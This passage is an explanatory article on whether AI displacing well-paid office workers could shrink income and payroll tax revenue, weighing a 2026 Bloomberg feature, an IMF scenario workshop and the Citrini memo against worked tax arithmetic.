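# Could AI collapse income-tax revenue? The July 2026 Bloomberg warning and the evidence

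## What the Bloomberg article argued

Income tax falls mostly on wages, but also on dividends, interest and capital gains (the profit from selling an asset, such as a share, for more than it cost). Most countries also charge payroll taxes, which fall only on wages and usually pay for pensions, health care or unemployment benefits. Together these taxes fund a large part of government spending in rich countries, and both depend on most adults working for a living. Economists have therefore asked what would happen to public budgets if artificial intelligence (AI) took over much of that work. In July 2026 the news agency Bloomberg brought the question to a wide audience in a feature. Its author thought a fall in income-tax revenue was a more likely catastrophe than a revolt of the machines.

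### The feature and its coverage

The link to the feature on Russian news sites contains the date 16 July 2026 and the English words "how ai could shrink income tax revenue and threaten economies". The rest of this account relies on press reports, mostly Russian, from 19 and 20 July. They quote the feature in translation, so this section paraphrases its argument and does not use Bloomberg's wording. The title on the Russian sites means roughly that this is the AI doomsday scenario no one talks about.

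*Назван неожиданный сценарий конца света из-за искусственного интеллекта* (Карпенко, 2026), a report for the Russian state news site Vesti, credits the feature to "Дэвид Рамли". In English that is David Ramli, who shares a byline with Bloomberg on several Fortune articles. A second report on the same site a day later, *Причиной конца цивилизации из-за ИИ может стать снижение налоговых поступлений* (Вести.ru), names him "Devin Ramil" and puts the first industrial revolution in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, about a century too early. Given these errors, no single detail in this coverage is strong evidence. Agreement between the reports is also weak support, since several contain the same sentences and were plainly based on one text.

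The fullest account is *Bloomberg описал сценарий "конца света" из-за ИИ, о котором никто не говорит* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета. By that account, Ramli starts from a meeting in December 2025, when 50 experts in finance and technology gathered at the Washington headquarters of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to model how AI might upend the world economy. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, by Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), is the IMF's own write-up. Ramli grants that the results were mixed, but sees the exercise as a sign of a growing understanding that the most pressing doomsday scenario may be a drop in income-tax receipts, which is more likely to end civilisation as people know it than killer robots or conscious computers.

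Some of the coverage blurs whether the doomsday reading is the IMF's or Bloomberg's. The headline of Life.ru's *«Конец света, о котором никто не говорит»* (2026) describes the IMF as discussing the most likely apocalypse, but the passage that Российская газета quotes attributes the doomsday reading to Bloomberg, which drew it from an exercise with ambiguous findings.

Ramli then recounts how industrialisation pushed peasants off the land and governments came to rely on taxing wages. In his telling, the new industry set off a run of political upheavals without making the population better off. According to Life.ru, economists including Anders Borg, a former finance minister of Sweden, draw a parallel with "Engels' pause", the years from 1801 to 1841 in which British productivity grew but wages, adjusted for prices, did not. Южный федеральный's *Bloomberg* (2026), a report on a regional Russian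 site, adds that Borg expects a similar shock to reach all the largest economies. The parallel matters for taxes because if output grows for forty years while pay stands still, a tax on pay brings in an ever smaller share of the economy, even if nobody is out of work.

Ramli writes that AI has barely begun to show its uses but already threatens whole categories of office work. When highly paid jobs disappear, even a fairly small rise in unemployment can hit public finances hard because income and payroll taxes supply so much of the revenue, as RIA Novosti relays in *СМИ назвали сценарий "конца света" из-за ИИ* (2026). Tax revenue would fall just as governments had to spend more on unemployment benefits, retraining and policing. Years of uncertainty would follow, then possibly decades of instability, perhaps enough to bring governments down.

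The reports cover remedies in less detail. Life.ru mentions a general consumption tax, with people's unwillingness to pay more as an obstacle, and says the IMF looks to coordinated government action and public consensus. Карпенко adds Ramli's remark that the world's richest and most powerful people understand what AI may do to the labour market but do not know how to fix the shortfall.

### Five links

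Ramli's argument breaks into five claims:

1. Office jobs disappear. AI displaces well-paid office workers in large numbers, where displacement means that a person loses a job because AI does the work, whether or not that person finds another.
2. Tax on wages falls more than in proportion. If one worker in a hundred loses a job, the government loses more than one percent of what it collects from wages.
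3. Other taxes do not fill the gap. Taxes on company profits, investment income and spending bring in too little extra to make up for it.
4. Spending rises. Benefits, retraining and policing cost more at the same time.
5. Instability follows. Governments cannot close the gap for years, and the strain turns into political upheaval.

The full doomsday scenario requires all five claims to hold. If each claim has a four-in-five chance of coming true, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all five is about one in three. A country could still suffer a good deal from the first four without its government falling.

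The coverage gives the least attention to the claim about other taxes, and none of the Russian reports cited above mentions corporate tax. The claim matters because a firm that stops paying a salary still has the money. It may pay the money to an AI supplier, keep it as profit or lower its prices, and the effect on the budget depends on how the government taxes whoever ends up with the money.

### Why one high salary matters more than two lower ones

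The claim that revenue falls proportionally more than the tax base follows from how most income taxes work. The tax base is the income, spending or property that a government taxes. Under a progressive income tax, the rate rises with income, but each rate applies only to the income within its band. Suppose a country charges nothing on the first 20,000 of a person's income, 20 percent on the part between 20,000 and 60,000, and 40 percent above that.

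Someone on 60,000 then pays 20 percent of 40,000, which is 8,000. Someone on 120,000 pays the same 8,000 plus 40 percent of the upper 60,000, for a total of 32,000. The average tax rate (tax paid divided by income) is about 13 percent for the lower salary and about 27 percent for the higher one. Two people on 60,000 together earn as much as one person on 120,000 but pay half as much income tax.

If all three worked for one firm and AI displaced only the best paid, the firm would cut a third of its jobs and half of its wage bill, and the government would lose two-thirds of the income tax it collected there. A modest rise in unemployment could therefore cause a large loss of income tax if the jobs lost are well paid. If AI displaced the two workers on 60,000 instead, unemployment would rise twice as much, but the loss of income tax would be half as big.

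Payroll taxes weaken the effect. They often have a single rate, and some stop at a ceiling. The main US payroll tax, which pays for Social Security pensions, for example, does not apply to wages above a yearly limit. The example now also includes a payroll tax of 15 percent on the first 90,000 of each worker's pay.

| Revenue lost if AI displaces | one worker on 120,000 | two workers on 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
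| Income tax | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| Payroll tax | 13,500 | 18,000 |
| Both | 45,500 | 34,000 |

Losing the high salary still costs the government more, but about a third more rather than twice as much. So Ramli's point is stronger for a country that relies on progressive income tax than for one that funds its welfare state with capped payroll taxes. The table also leaves out any tax the government collects on the money the firm saves, and assumes the displaced workers earn nothing afterwards.

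### How much revenue comes from work

*Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study by Price and Suresh (2026) for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, reports that individual and payroll taxes supplied 84 percent of US federal revenue in 2024. As in the three-person firm, Price and Suresh write, income is concentrated among people in highly paid white-collar jobs, so replacing them would have an outsize effect on federal revenue.

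The Bloomberg article describes payroll tax and individual income tax as collected from labour income, but individual income tax also falls on capital income, including dividends, interest, rents, capital gains and the profits that some business owners report on their personal returns. The share of federal revenue that comes from work is therefore lower than the 84 percent that the two taxes raise together. This matters because if AI cuts salaries and raises share prices, tax on capital gains would replace some of the income tax lost on wages, provided that the owners sell their shares and the government taxes the gains at a decent rate.

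In the United Kingdom, income tax and national insurance (the British payroll tax) made up 42 percent of tax revenue in the 2024/25 tax year, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. That is half the American figure. If receipts from these taxes fell by a tenth and nothing else changed, the US federal government would lose 8.4 percent of its revenue and the British government 4.2 percent. The gap is partly real, since Britain has a value added tax, a broad tax on spending, and the United States has no national equivalent. It also arises because the American figure leaves out states and cities, which raise much of their money from taxes on sales and property.

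Across a wider set of countries, the dependence looks heavy, though less so than in the United States. In a comparison of 2024 revenues, the German bank LBBW (2026) found that income taxes and social contributions (the usual European name for payroll taxes) bring in more than half of tax revenue in almost all of them. Like the RAND study, LBBW simplifies by treating this as revenue from employment. Its economists expect these revenues to dry up when the labour share falls. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the rest, the capital share, goes to owners. They also point out that governments have little room to borrow more, because the debt ratio, meaning government debt as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year), has reached almost 110 percent in the advanced economies, up from less than 70 percent at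 the start of the century.

### Was nobody talking about it?

The claim of general silence in the feature's title is wrong. Five months earlier, on 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, a fictional memo dated 30 June 2028 that looks back on an economic crash. The memo made much the same argument as the feature and circulated on Wall Street. Its preface calls it a scenario, not a prediction.

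In the story, US unemployment stands at 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, has fallen 38 percent since October 2026. The cause is a loop in which firms lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI, the AI improves, and the firms lay off more. Laid-off workers buy less, so the companies that used to sell to them also use AI to cut costs. The loop doesn't slow down, because each firm spends more on AI even as its total spending falls.

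Near the end, Citrini Research turns to public finances and describes the federal revenue base as essentially "a tax on human time". In its scenario, federal receipts in the first months of 2028 are 12 percent below the forecast of the Congressional Budget Office, which makes budget projections for Congress, and the labour share has fallen from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent. The two numbers are roughly consistent. With GDP unchanged, the fall in the labour share would cut labour income by 18 percent. If 84 percent of federal revenue moved in step with labour income, revenue would fall by about 15 percent, before counting any extra tax on profits.

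All five of Ramli's links are already in the memo. In it, spending rises because a benefit system built for temporary job losses has to support people no one will hire back at their old pay. Investors begin to worry more about the bonds of US states that depend on income tax than about those of states without one. Politicians argue over direct payments to displaced workers and a tax on the computing that runs AI models, while protesters blockade the San Francisco offices of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks.

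One of its characters, a product manager earning $180,000 a year, loses her job, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Her pay falls by 75 percent, but under the invented tax schedule used above, her income tax would fall by 91 percent, from $56,000 to $5,000. She counts as employed once she starts driving, so a country could have many people like her and still have a low unemployment rate.

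The memo is worth very little as evidence. Citrini Research made up the numbers to tell a coherent story, and the tax shortfall is a minor part of it. Most of the damage comes through consumer spending, loans to software companies and mortgages. *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought*, a critique on the LessWrong forum, calls the memo excellent speculative fiction that does not let reality get in the way of its ideas. Alap Shah, the investor who came up with the premise, also had money at stake. He said that "we" generally hold short positions, which pay off when a share price falls, in businesses that AI seems likely to disrupt (Taipei Times, 2026).

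But the memo is strong evidence that people were talking. Taipei Times reported that it fuelled a selloff in shares. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) raised the question of whether AI would push more of the national income toward the owners of capital. Euronews had already used the word "doomsday", which became the theme of Bloomberg's feature, in the headline *AI doomsday?* (Desmarais, 2026). Shah went on Bloomberg's television channel that week to ask governments to tax the windfall gains from AI.

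The worry is a good deal older than that:

- In 2017 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, proposed a "robot tax", an episode that The Asset's *Taxing AI to serve public good* recalls. He reasoned that a factory worker's wage bears tax and that a robot doing the same job should bear something similar.
- In May 2024 a speech at the IMF, published as IMF's *Crisis Amplifier* (2024), warned that an AI crisis in the next few years would find countries with high debt and low growth, and so with little capacity to help workers. The first of its three recommendations was that tax systems should not inefficiently favour automation over people.
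- In June 2024 an IMF discussion paper on generative AI and fiscal policy took up the damage to government revenue from automated jobs. Fewer workers means less income tax, as TechSpot put it in a news report on the paper.
- In 2025 RAND released the first version of the study by Price and Suresh.
- In December 2025 the IMF held the meeting with which Ramli begins.

Academic economists also make this argument. Korinek and Lockwood write in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the usual tax bases may erode "precisely when the need for redistribution is greatest", which is the same squeeze between revenue and spending that Ramli describes. Ramli himself, as quoted in Российская газета, refers to a growing understanding among people who study the issue, which implies that they already discuss it.

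The article's title could have made a weaker claim, that many people had raised the alarm but few governments had a plan. Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* makes that claim, calling the problem one that "most AI strategies have not yet seriously reckoned with". This is consistent with Ramli's remark about powerful people who see the shortfall coming and do not know what to do about it.

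On 12 October 2026, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva warned of an approaching AI "tsunami" in employment and taxation, according to RT's *Глава МВФ предупредила о «надвигающимся цунами» ИИ в сфере занятости и налогов* (2026). Two days later, the Thai business daily bangkokbiznews (2026) described a debate at the IMF's meetings over whether to tax chips, computing power or the use of AI services. The paper reported that a tax that slowed the replacement of workers might protect jobs but would also delay gains in productivity and wages.

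## What the IMF workshop found

Ramli opens with a workshop that the IMF held on 10 and 11 December 2025 with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, a University of Virginia research group headed by the economist Anton Korinek. Barhoumi and colleagues published a note on the results in April 2026. The note supports what Ramli says about how AI could weaken the income tax, but it does not rank lost tax revenue above the other dangers of AI.

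### A day of papers and a closed exercise

The first day was an ordinary conference, with a keynote by the head of RAND, talks on the technology, a panel on governance and seven economics papers (IMF, *Workshop on Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Only one paper was about fiscal policy (taxes and public spending), but several others are relevant to Ramli's argument.

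Ioana Marinescu and Konrad Körding divide the economy into work that people can do remotely and work that needs someone physically present. As AI takes over the remote work, people move into the physical work. Wages may rise at first because the economy is more productive, then fall as more people share the same buildings and equipment. Barhoumi and colleagues infer that neither a sharp collapse in wages nor explosive growth is likely without a major structural change.

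David Autor and Neil Thompson look at which part of a job automation replaces. Satellite navigation replaced the expert part of driving a taxi, so more people could do the job, and pay stagnated or fell. Proofreading software replaces the simpler part of an editor's work, which leaves fewer but better-paid editors. A progressive income tax collects less when more people share the same total pay, as in the taxi case, so a government could lose revenue while employment rises.

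AI could also raise government borrowing costs, whatever happens to jobs. The note cites a paper by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish on how investors' expectations of very fast growth from AI may raise interest rates before the growth arrives. For a government that owes 110 percent of GDP, about the average LBBW gives for advanced economies, each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost 1.1 percent of GDP a year. Barhoumi and colleagues see little sign in current interest rates that investors expect such growth.

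The scenario exercise was a closed-door session that took up half of the second day. It ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what was said but not who said it. The note's main text gives "around 50 participants", but an appendix lists about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts. So Ramli's 50 experts in finance and technology were probably nearer 45, and about two-thirds of them worked for the IMF. The outside experts came from nine institutions, including Google DeepMind, the US Federal Reserve Board, RAND and several universities. No finance ministry or national tax authority is on the list.

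The organisers split the participants into six groups of seven or eight. Each group worked on one of two scenarios and on particular subjects, including growth, jobs, trade, migration and financial stability. Public finances and monetary policy were under one subject heading. In the first session, the groups worked out what would happen over five years if governments changed nothing. In the second, they added the government responses they thought likely or important, and speakers then reported to the whole room.

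### Two scenarios with the same AI

Both scenarios assume that AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and that by the early 2030s it can do a wide range of mental work and, with robots, manual work. They differ in diffusion, the spread of these capabilities into actual use by firms.

| | Baseline diffusion | Runaway diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Many countries restrict AI and protect jobs | Very few limits |
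| Services | Significant use, held back by licensing rules and the cost of human supervision | AI works in finance, health care and education with minimal supervision |
| Factories, mines and building sites | Safety standards and job protection slow the robots down | Robots spread quickly and build more robots |
| Firms | Many struggle at first to use AI | Some have few employees or none |

Here "baseline" means only the slower of two futures, though the word usually means the future a forecaster thinks most likely. It is a strange future, with machines that match human experts and a scare in financial markets in 2027, when the returns on AI disappoint investors.

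Barhoumi and colleagues report that the organisers wanted to prepare for events outside the normal range, so they took the timetable from the heads of leading AI companies, whose projections were much faster than the median economic forecast. The wording on how many cognitive and manual tasks AI would do varies, from "many" in the invitation to "a wide range" in the main text of the note and "most" in the appendix. This difference matters a good deal for tax revenue, because displaced workers can only move into tasks that AI does not do as well or as cheaply.

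### What the participants concluded about budgets

The note's conclusions on tax fill a single paragraph. Barhoumi and colleagues write that the personal income tax base weakens as people lose jobs and wage income falls, most of all under runaway diffusion. They find this holds even after allowing for higher pay among those who keep their jobs.

That last claim is stronger than it looks, because raises can protect income-tax revenue even when total pay falls. Under the invented tax schedule from the previous section, five workers earning 50,000 each would pay 6,000 apiece in income tax, or 30,000 in total. If AI displaced one of them, the other four would have to pay 7,500 each to make up the loss, which they would do on a salary of 57,500. A 15 percent raise would therefore maintain income-tax revenue after a fifth of the jobs had gone, although total pay and revenue from a flat payroll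 tax would both fall by 8 percent. The participants evidently thought that raises would fall short of roughly this level. The note gives no estimate of the raises, so readers can't check that judgement.

Taxing companies instead would only partly work, according to the note, because a few large firms would earn much of the profit, companies can move capital to countries that tax it lightly, and governments compete to attract them. The advice is to tax economic rents, meaning profits above what is needed to make an investment worthwhile, and to avoid blunt "robot taxes".

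The problem is worst for countries that buy AI services but do not produce them. When a Portuguese firm replaces a bookkeeper with a subscription to an American AI service, Portugal loses the tax on the bookkeeper's salary. The firm can deduct the subscription from its taxable profit, just as it deducted the salary, so Portugal gets extra corporate tax only on whatever the firm saves. Most of the supplier's profit is taxable in other countries. Adrian Brown, the founder of the Windfall Trust, made the same point at the IMF's annual meetings in October 2026. As bangkokbiznews reported, he added that AI may make some services very cheap or free, leaving governments with fewer sales to tax.

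Government spending rises at the same time. Many countries tie unemployment benefits and pensions to past employment, and Barhoumi and colleagues expect such systems to work less well when jobs are scarce. Governments would need benefits that they can expand quickly and that do not depend on past employment. In more extreme cases, they could face pressure to pay a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They might also want to invest in power grids and data centres, but would have the least room in their budgets to do so under runaway diffusion.

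All this supports three of Ramli's five links: jobs disappear, other taxes do not fill the gap, and spending rises. It gives weaker support to his claim that revenue falls more than proportionally as jobs are lost. In the note, AI displaces routine office and manual work, while some highly skilled people benefit especially because AI complements their work. Under baseline diffusion, licensing rules and unions protect older workers, leaving younger, less experienced workers at greater risk. Young workers in routine jobs usually pay less income tax than the well-paid professionals in Ramli's account, so the government would lose less revenue per job, at least at first.

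How much trouble governments face depends largely on how fast firms adopt AI. The authors write that slow, uneven adoption remains broadly compatible with existing budget rules and policies, though the pressure persists. Rapid adoption across the whole economy strains the system. But a country gains little by being slow, and the authors warn that countries with weak administrations could get stuck with slow adoption, weak growth and an eroded tax base together.

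### What a scenario exercise can establish

Two years before the workshop, Korinek argued in the IMF's magazine, F&D (2023), that planning for several futures makes risks tangible and helps governments draw up contingency plans. *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in the exercise, describes scenarios as tools for "pressure-testing assumptions". Neither use requires an estimate of how likely a scenario is.

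The exercise does well by that standard. It traced how a country could become more productive and still have trouble paying its bills, and its reasoning is clear enough for a tax lawyer to check. It also showed that a budget office that assumes a stable labour share would miss the problem, even if its arithmetic were right. Barhoumi and colleagues suggest that fiscal analysis could include scenarios in which the labour share keeps falling, and that governments need nearly real-time data on where firms are using AI.

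The note is poor evidence on how likely a revenue crisis is or how big one would be. It contains no probability for either scenario, no estimate of lost revenue, and no count of how many participants held any given view. Because of the Chatham House Rule, a reader also cannot tell whether a remark about corporate tax came from a tax economist or an AI researcher.

The organisers assumed the rapid advances in AI, so these are not a finding either. They also assumed much of the job loss. According to the appendix, both scenarios had AI replacing human workers across sectors, and the description of runaway diffusion already had it displacing many jobs. The first of Ramli's links was therefore largely an assumption. The participants' contribution was to work out what would follow for taxes and spending.

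The exercise could not test the last link in his argument, decades of instability, because it covered only five years. It also could not show that governments would fail to respond, because participants were told to assume no response in one session and to supply one in the other.

### The note and the article compared

The note is calmer and much broader than Ramli's feature. Fiscal policy is one of four areas in its summary of policy implications, alongside monetary policy, financial stability, and a mixed group that includes competition and international cooperation. The note raises concerns about bank customers who lose their jobs and default, firms that borrow to build data centres, and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. Both of its scenarios project that AI will raise output. That alone would give governments more income to tax, but the note does not say whether the gain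 would outweigh the loss of wage income.

The authors foresee that the transition could bring long periods of displacement and financial stress, and they write repeatedly about public trust and social cohesion. They do not forecast that governments will fall, and the harms they describe are much less severe than the end of civilisation.

Press reports departed further from the IMF's note. *МВФ назвав несподівану загрозу ШІ для економіки* (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the participants themselves named the loss of office workers, and of the income tax they pay, as the biggest threat. The note contains no such ranking. Someone at the workshop may still have said it, and the Chatham House Rule would have allowed a participant to repeat it to a journalist. The published record therefore does not prove the report wrong, but the ranking has no public source at the IMF.

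Even the milder conclusions are the views of the note's authors and, according to its disclaimer, do not necessarily represent those of the IMF, its board or its management.

The workshop was also less independent of earlier warnings than its IMF setting suggests. The IMF developed the scenarios with the Windfall Trust, whose staff helped run it. The trust publishes its own warnings about shrinking tax bases, and in October Brown presented the trust's simulation of falling revenue at the IMF's meetings. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, the trust also co-hosted a similar two-scenario workshop for 46 people in Washington in July 2026. Korinek also had a published view, and a month after the IMF workshop, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) restated their argument about eroding tax bases in *The future of tax policy*.

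This doesn't make the reasoning wrong, and the IMF economists who filled most of the seats were free to reject it. But the Windfall Trust's papers, Korinek's papers and the IMF exercise are not three separate confirmations, because some of the same people were involved in more than one of them.

### What the IMF has said since

The IMF's leadership has since moved closer to the Bloomberg warning. On 12 October 2026, Georgieva, who heads the IMF, warned of a "tsunami", which The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) summarised as a concern that AI could tilt the economy toward capital and away from labour. Three days later, in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) wrote that AI may raise growth but could also "reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base". She urged governments to re-examine their medium-term budget plans with this in mind.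 Her position gives these statements more weight than a staff note, though "could" does not indicate how likely the effects are.

In the same article, Georgieva estimated that AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade, which would leave output about 5 percent higher at the end. If a country that collects 40 percent of GDP in tax got the average boost, its revenue could fall to about 38 percent of GDP before it collected less money than it would have without AI. The country could therefore afford a small erosion of its tax base, provided that spending did not rise as well. Georgieva also wrote that AI had so far had "no apparent impact on the job market".

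Other IMF statements are similar in tone. In September, the IMF told European Union ministers that AI could lift growth but add to economic strains, and that 60 percent of workers in advanced European economies were exposed to it (Reuters, *IMF tells EU ministers AI could boost growth but increase economic strains*, 2026). That 60 percent includes people whose work AI may improve, so it is not a forecast of lost taxpayers. In November, *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (Mann, 2026) reported that the IMF wanted tax systems to adapt because AI may shrink taxable income, but that it did not propose a tax on AI itself.

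The IMF also thinks that many governments could collect more from the taxes they already have. *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue* (Lawder 2026) summarises its October study of tax design. Countries about two-thirds of the way up the ranking for strength of tax administration collect 1.7 percent of GDP more than countries one-third of the way up. That is nearly as much as the two-point slip in the example above. Some of the difference probably reflects other traits that well-run countries share, so a government that improved only its tax office would probably gain less.

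Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, reported Georgieva's view that the net effect of AI on jobs is positive, but that many of the new jobs will be in services, which "don't pay a lot". Her example was young people who would once have gone into routine professional work but end up serving in a Starbucks. Under the invented tax schedule, someone who earns 25,000 in a café instead of 60,000 in an office pays 1,000 in income tax instead of 8,000. If that person never had the office job, no firm has laid anyone off, so counts of jobs lost to AI don't capture the 7,000 in lost tax.

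## How replacing a worker with AI changes tax revenue

When a firm replaces a worker with AI, the government loses the tax on the worker's pay but may collect some tax on the money the firm saves. How much it recovers depends on who ends up with that money and on what the worker does next.

### Where $100 of wages can go

Suppose a firm saves $100 in wages, on which the government used to collect $26 in income and payroll tax. Suppose also that the government collects an average of 15 percent of capital income and, for now, that the AI costs nothing to run.

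The firm might keep the $100 as profit and pay tax on it at home. The government would then collect $15, which is $11 less than before. Or the AI supplier might charge the full $100 and book the profit in another country, as with the Portuguese bookkeeper. The home government would then lose the full $26, although it may get a little back later if some of the supplier's shareholders live there.

Competition might instead force the firm to cut its prices by $100 in total. Its customers are better off, but they pay no income tax on what they save, so the government is again $26 short. But if the government buys a fifth of what the firm sells, it saves $20 and is only $6 worse off. Most governments would save much less, because they spend so much on pensions and on the pay of teachers, nurses and soldiers. Falling prices also raise existing debt as a share of GDP. A government that owes 110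 percent of GDP would owe about 116 percent if prices and incomes fell by 5 percent.

Overall prices may not fall much even if AI makes some services very cheap. Most central banks aim for inflation of about 2 percent a year, so they would probably cut interest rates until other prices and incomes rose faster. Part of the gain from cheap AI would then become income that the government could tax.

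All this assumes the worker never works again. If she finds a job that pays $60, the government also collects $15.60 on her new wage.

| Where the $100 goes | Tax on it | Change in revenue if she stays out of work | Change in revenue if she finds a job at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at home | $15 | −$11.00 | +$4.60 |
| Profit abroad | $0 | −$26.00 | −$10.40 |
| Lower prices | $0 | −$26.00 | −$10.40 |

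If the profit stays at home and she finds a new job that pays more than about $42, the government comes out ahead at these rates, because the economy produces everything it did before plus whatever she produces in the new job. So she could take a pay cut of more than half without costing the government anything, as long as she does not take the job from someone else. If the profit goes abroad, any pay cut costs the government money.

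The government also loses money while a displaced worker is between jobs. Price and Suresh expect the shock to federal finances to match that of a recession, even if displaced workers find new jobs at similar pay.

### The revenue formula

For a whole economy, the same reasoning fits on one line:

R = Y[tL·s + tK(1 − s)]

Here R is tax revenue, Y is national income, s is the labour share, and tL and tK are the average tax rates on labour income and capital income. The formula leaves out taxes on spending and property.

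If tL is 26 percent, tK is 15 percent and the labour share is 57 percent, revenue is 0.26 × 0.57 + 0.15 × 0.43, or 21.3 percent of national income. If the labour share then falls to 47 percent, about the same drop as in Citrini Research's memo, revenue falls to 0.26 × 0.47 + 0.15 × 0.53, or 20.2 percent. National income would have to be about 5.5 percent higher for the government to collect as much as before.

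These illustrative rates are close to those that *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) uses for the richest fifth of US households. Rates differ for other people and in other countries.

A 5.5 percent gain in income is modest for a technology that can do a large part of the economy's work. But with a labour share of 47 percent, workers' total pay would still be 13 percent lower than at the start, even though tax revenue had fully recovered. The government could balance its budget only if it did not have to spend more on the people who lost that pay.

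The loss of revenue, as a share of income, is the fall in the labour share times the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital. In the example, 10 percent of income times a gap of 11 percentage points gives a loss of 1.1 percent of income. If the two rates were the same, the loss would be zero. The gap varies between countries. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) applies a longer version of the formula to the 27 members of the European Union. In its main scenario, automation widens the budget deficit more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Most of the variation between countries comes from the tax gap.

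John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimate that rapid AI growth would bring in roughly twice as much extra US tax revenue if the labour and capital shares stayed at their 2026 levels, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026).

The formula treats tL as fixed, and this weakness matters for Ramli's argument. Under a progressive income tax, tL falls when the best-paid jobs disappear and rises when top salaries grow faster than the rest. If tL fell from 26 to 24 percent while the labour share fell to 47 percent, revenue would drop to 19.2 percent of income, and income would have to rise by about 11 percent to make up for it. A small change in who loses work can therefore double the growth a government needs. Iselin and Nunn note that AI could also raise revenue if it made pay more unequal.

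There is also some doubt about what s should measure. Muresianu writes in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that the US labour share has stayed around 70 percent since 1940, well above the 57 percent used here. He measures it after subtracting some taxes and depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out. A share of GDP counts depreciation as part of capital's portion, but companies deduct it from their taxable profits. AI chips go out of date within years. If the labour share of GDP falls because firms spend more on replacing chips, that part of the shift brings in no tax on capital, and 15 percent is too high.

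#### How far would the labour share have to fall?

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by the US technology policy think tank ITIF, is more reassuring. ITIF estimates that the labour share would have to fall from 57 to roughly 52 percent in a single year for US tax revenue to drop below the previous year's level. For revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21 percent, which ITIF considers bordering on implausible.

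ITIF overstates the damage in one respect, because it subtracts the lost tax on wages but adds no tax on the capital income that replaces them. The bigger problem is that ITIF's test compares revenue with the dollar amount collected in the first year, while prices, pensions and health care costs keep rising. If national income grew 4 percent a year in dollar terms, about what ITIF assumes, it would be 48 percent larger after ten years. At tK = 15 percent, revenue would then pass the test even if nobody earned a wage. A government would be in serious trouble long before it failed this test, because it would be paying current bills with the revenue of ten years earlier.

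### One office job under the 2026 US tax schedule

An earlier section used an invented tax schedule to calculate how much income tax the government lost when the product manager in Citrini Research's memo lost her $180,000 job. The calculation below uses the actual US schedule for 2026 and assumes that she is single, has no other income and claims only the standard deduction.

According to the IRS (2025), the US tax authority, the standard deduction exempts the first $16,100 of her income. She pays 10 percent on the next $12,400, 12 percent on the next $38,000, 22 percent on the next $55,300 and 24 percent on the remaining $58,200. Her income tax comes to $31,934.

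Payroll tax adds nearly as much. The Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* gives a rate of 6.2 percent each for worker and employer on wages up to $184,500, which covers her whole salary. Each also pays 1.45 percent for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, so she and her employer pay $13,770 each. The government therefore collects $59,474 in income and payroll tax. This is 31 percent of the $193,770 the firm saves when she goes, which includes its half of the payroll tax.

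The replacement tax revenue depends on what happens to the $193,770. The last column assumes she finds an ordinary job at $45,000, on which she and her new employer pay $10,105 in federal tax.

| What becomes of the $193,770 | Federal tax on it | Total if she also finds a job at $45,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It stays her salary and payroll tax | $59,474 | – |
| Profit, with 21 percent corporate tax only | $40,692 | $50,797 |
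| Profit, plus 23.8 percent tax when a shareholder sells at once | $77,124 | $87,229 |
| Profit, with 15 percent tax overall | $29,066 | $39,171 |
| Profit abroad, or lower prices | $0 | $10,105 |

Her pay falls by 75 percent and her taxes by 83 percent. In the first example, a worker who found a job at 60 percent of her old pay left the government better off if the profit stayed in the country. Here the government loses a third of its revenue if it collects 15 percent on the profit, because her old salary was taxed at more than 26 percent and her new salary is much smaller.

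The odd result in the table is the $77,124, which uses the corporate tax rate and the top rate on long-term capital gains. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* compares both with a top rate of 37 percent on wages. The company and its shareholder would together pay about 40 percent, because the company pays tax on its profit and the shareholder then pays tax on what is left, although each rate alone is much lower than the rate on wages. At its headline rates, the United States taxes this profit more heavily than it taxed her work.

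In practice it collects far less, and Price and Suresh conclude that the corporate rate would have to roughly double for AI profits to bear as much tax as labour. Doubling would bring the rate to about 42 percent. In the product manager's case, a 31 percent rate would be enough if the company paid it on all its savings. The two figures would agree if companies paid the full rate on only about three-quarters of their profits.

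### Why governments collect less from capital

Much of the difference comes from how tax law treats investment. Suppose a company buys a $100 server that brings in $110 over the next year and is then worthless. If the company can deduct the $100 only as the server wears out, it pays 21 percent of its $10 profit, or $2.10, in tax and earns a 7.9 percent return after tax.

If the company can deduct the whole $100 on the day it buys the server, it immediately saves $21 in tax, so the server costs it $79. A year later the server has brought in $110. The company pays 21 percent of that in tax, or $23.10, and keeps $86.90. That is 10 percent more than $79, the same return it would have earned with no tax. The government has in effect paid $21 of the server's price in exchange for 21 percent of the revenue.

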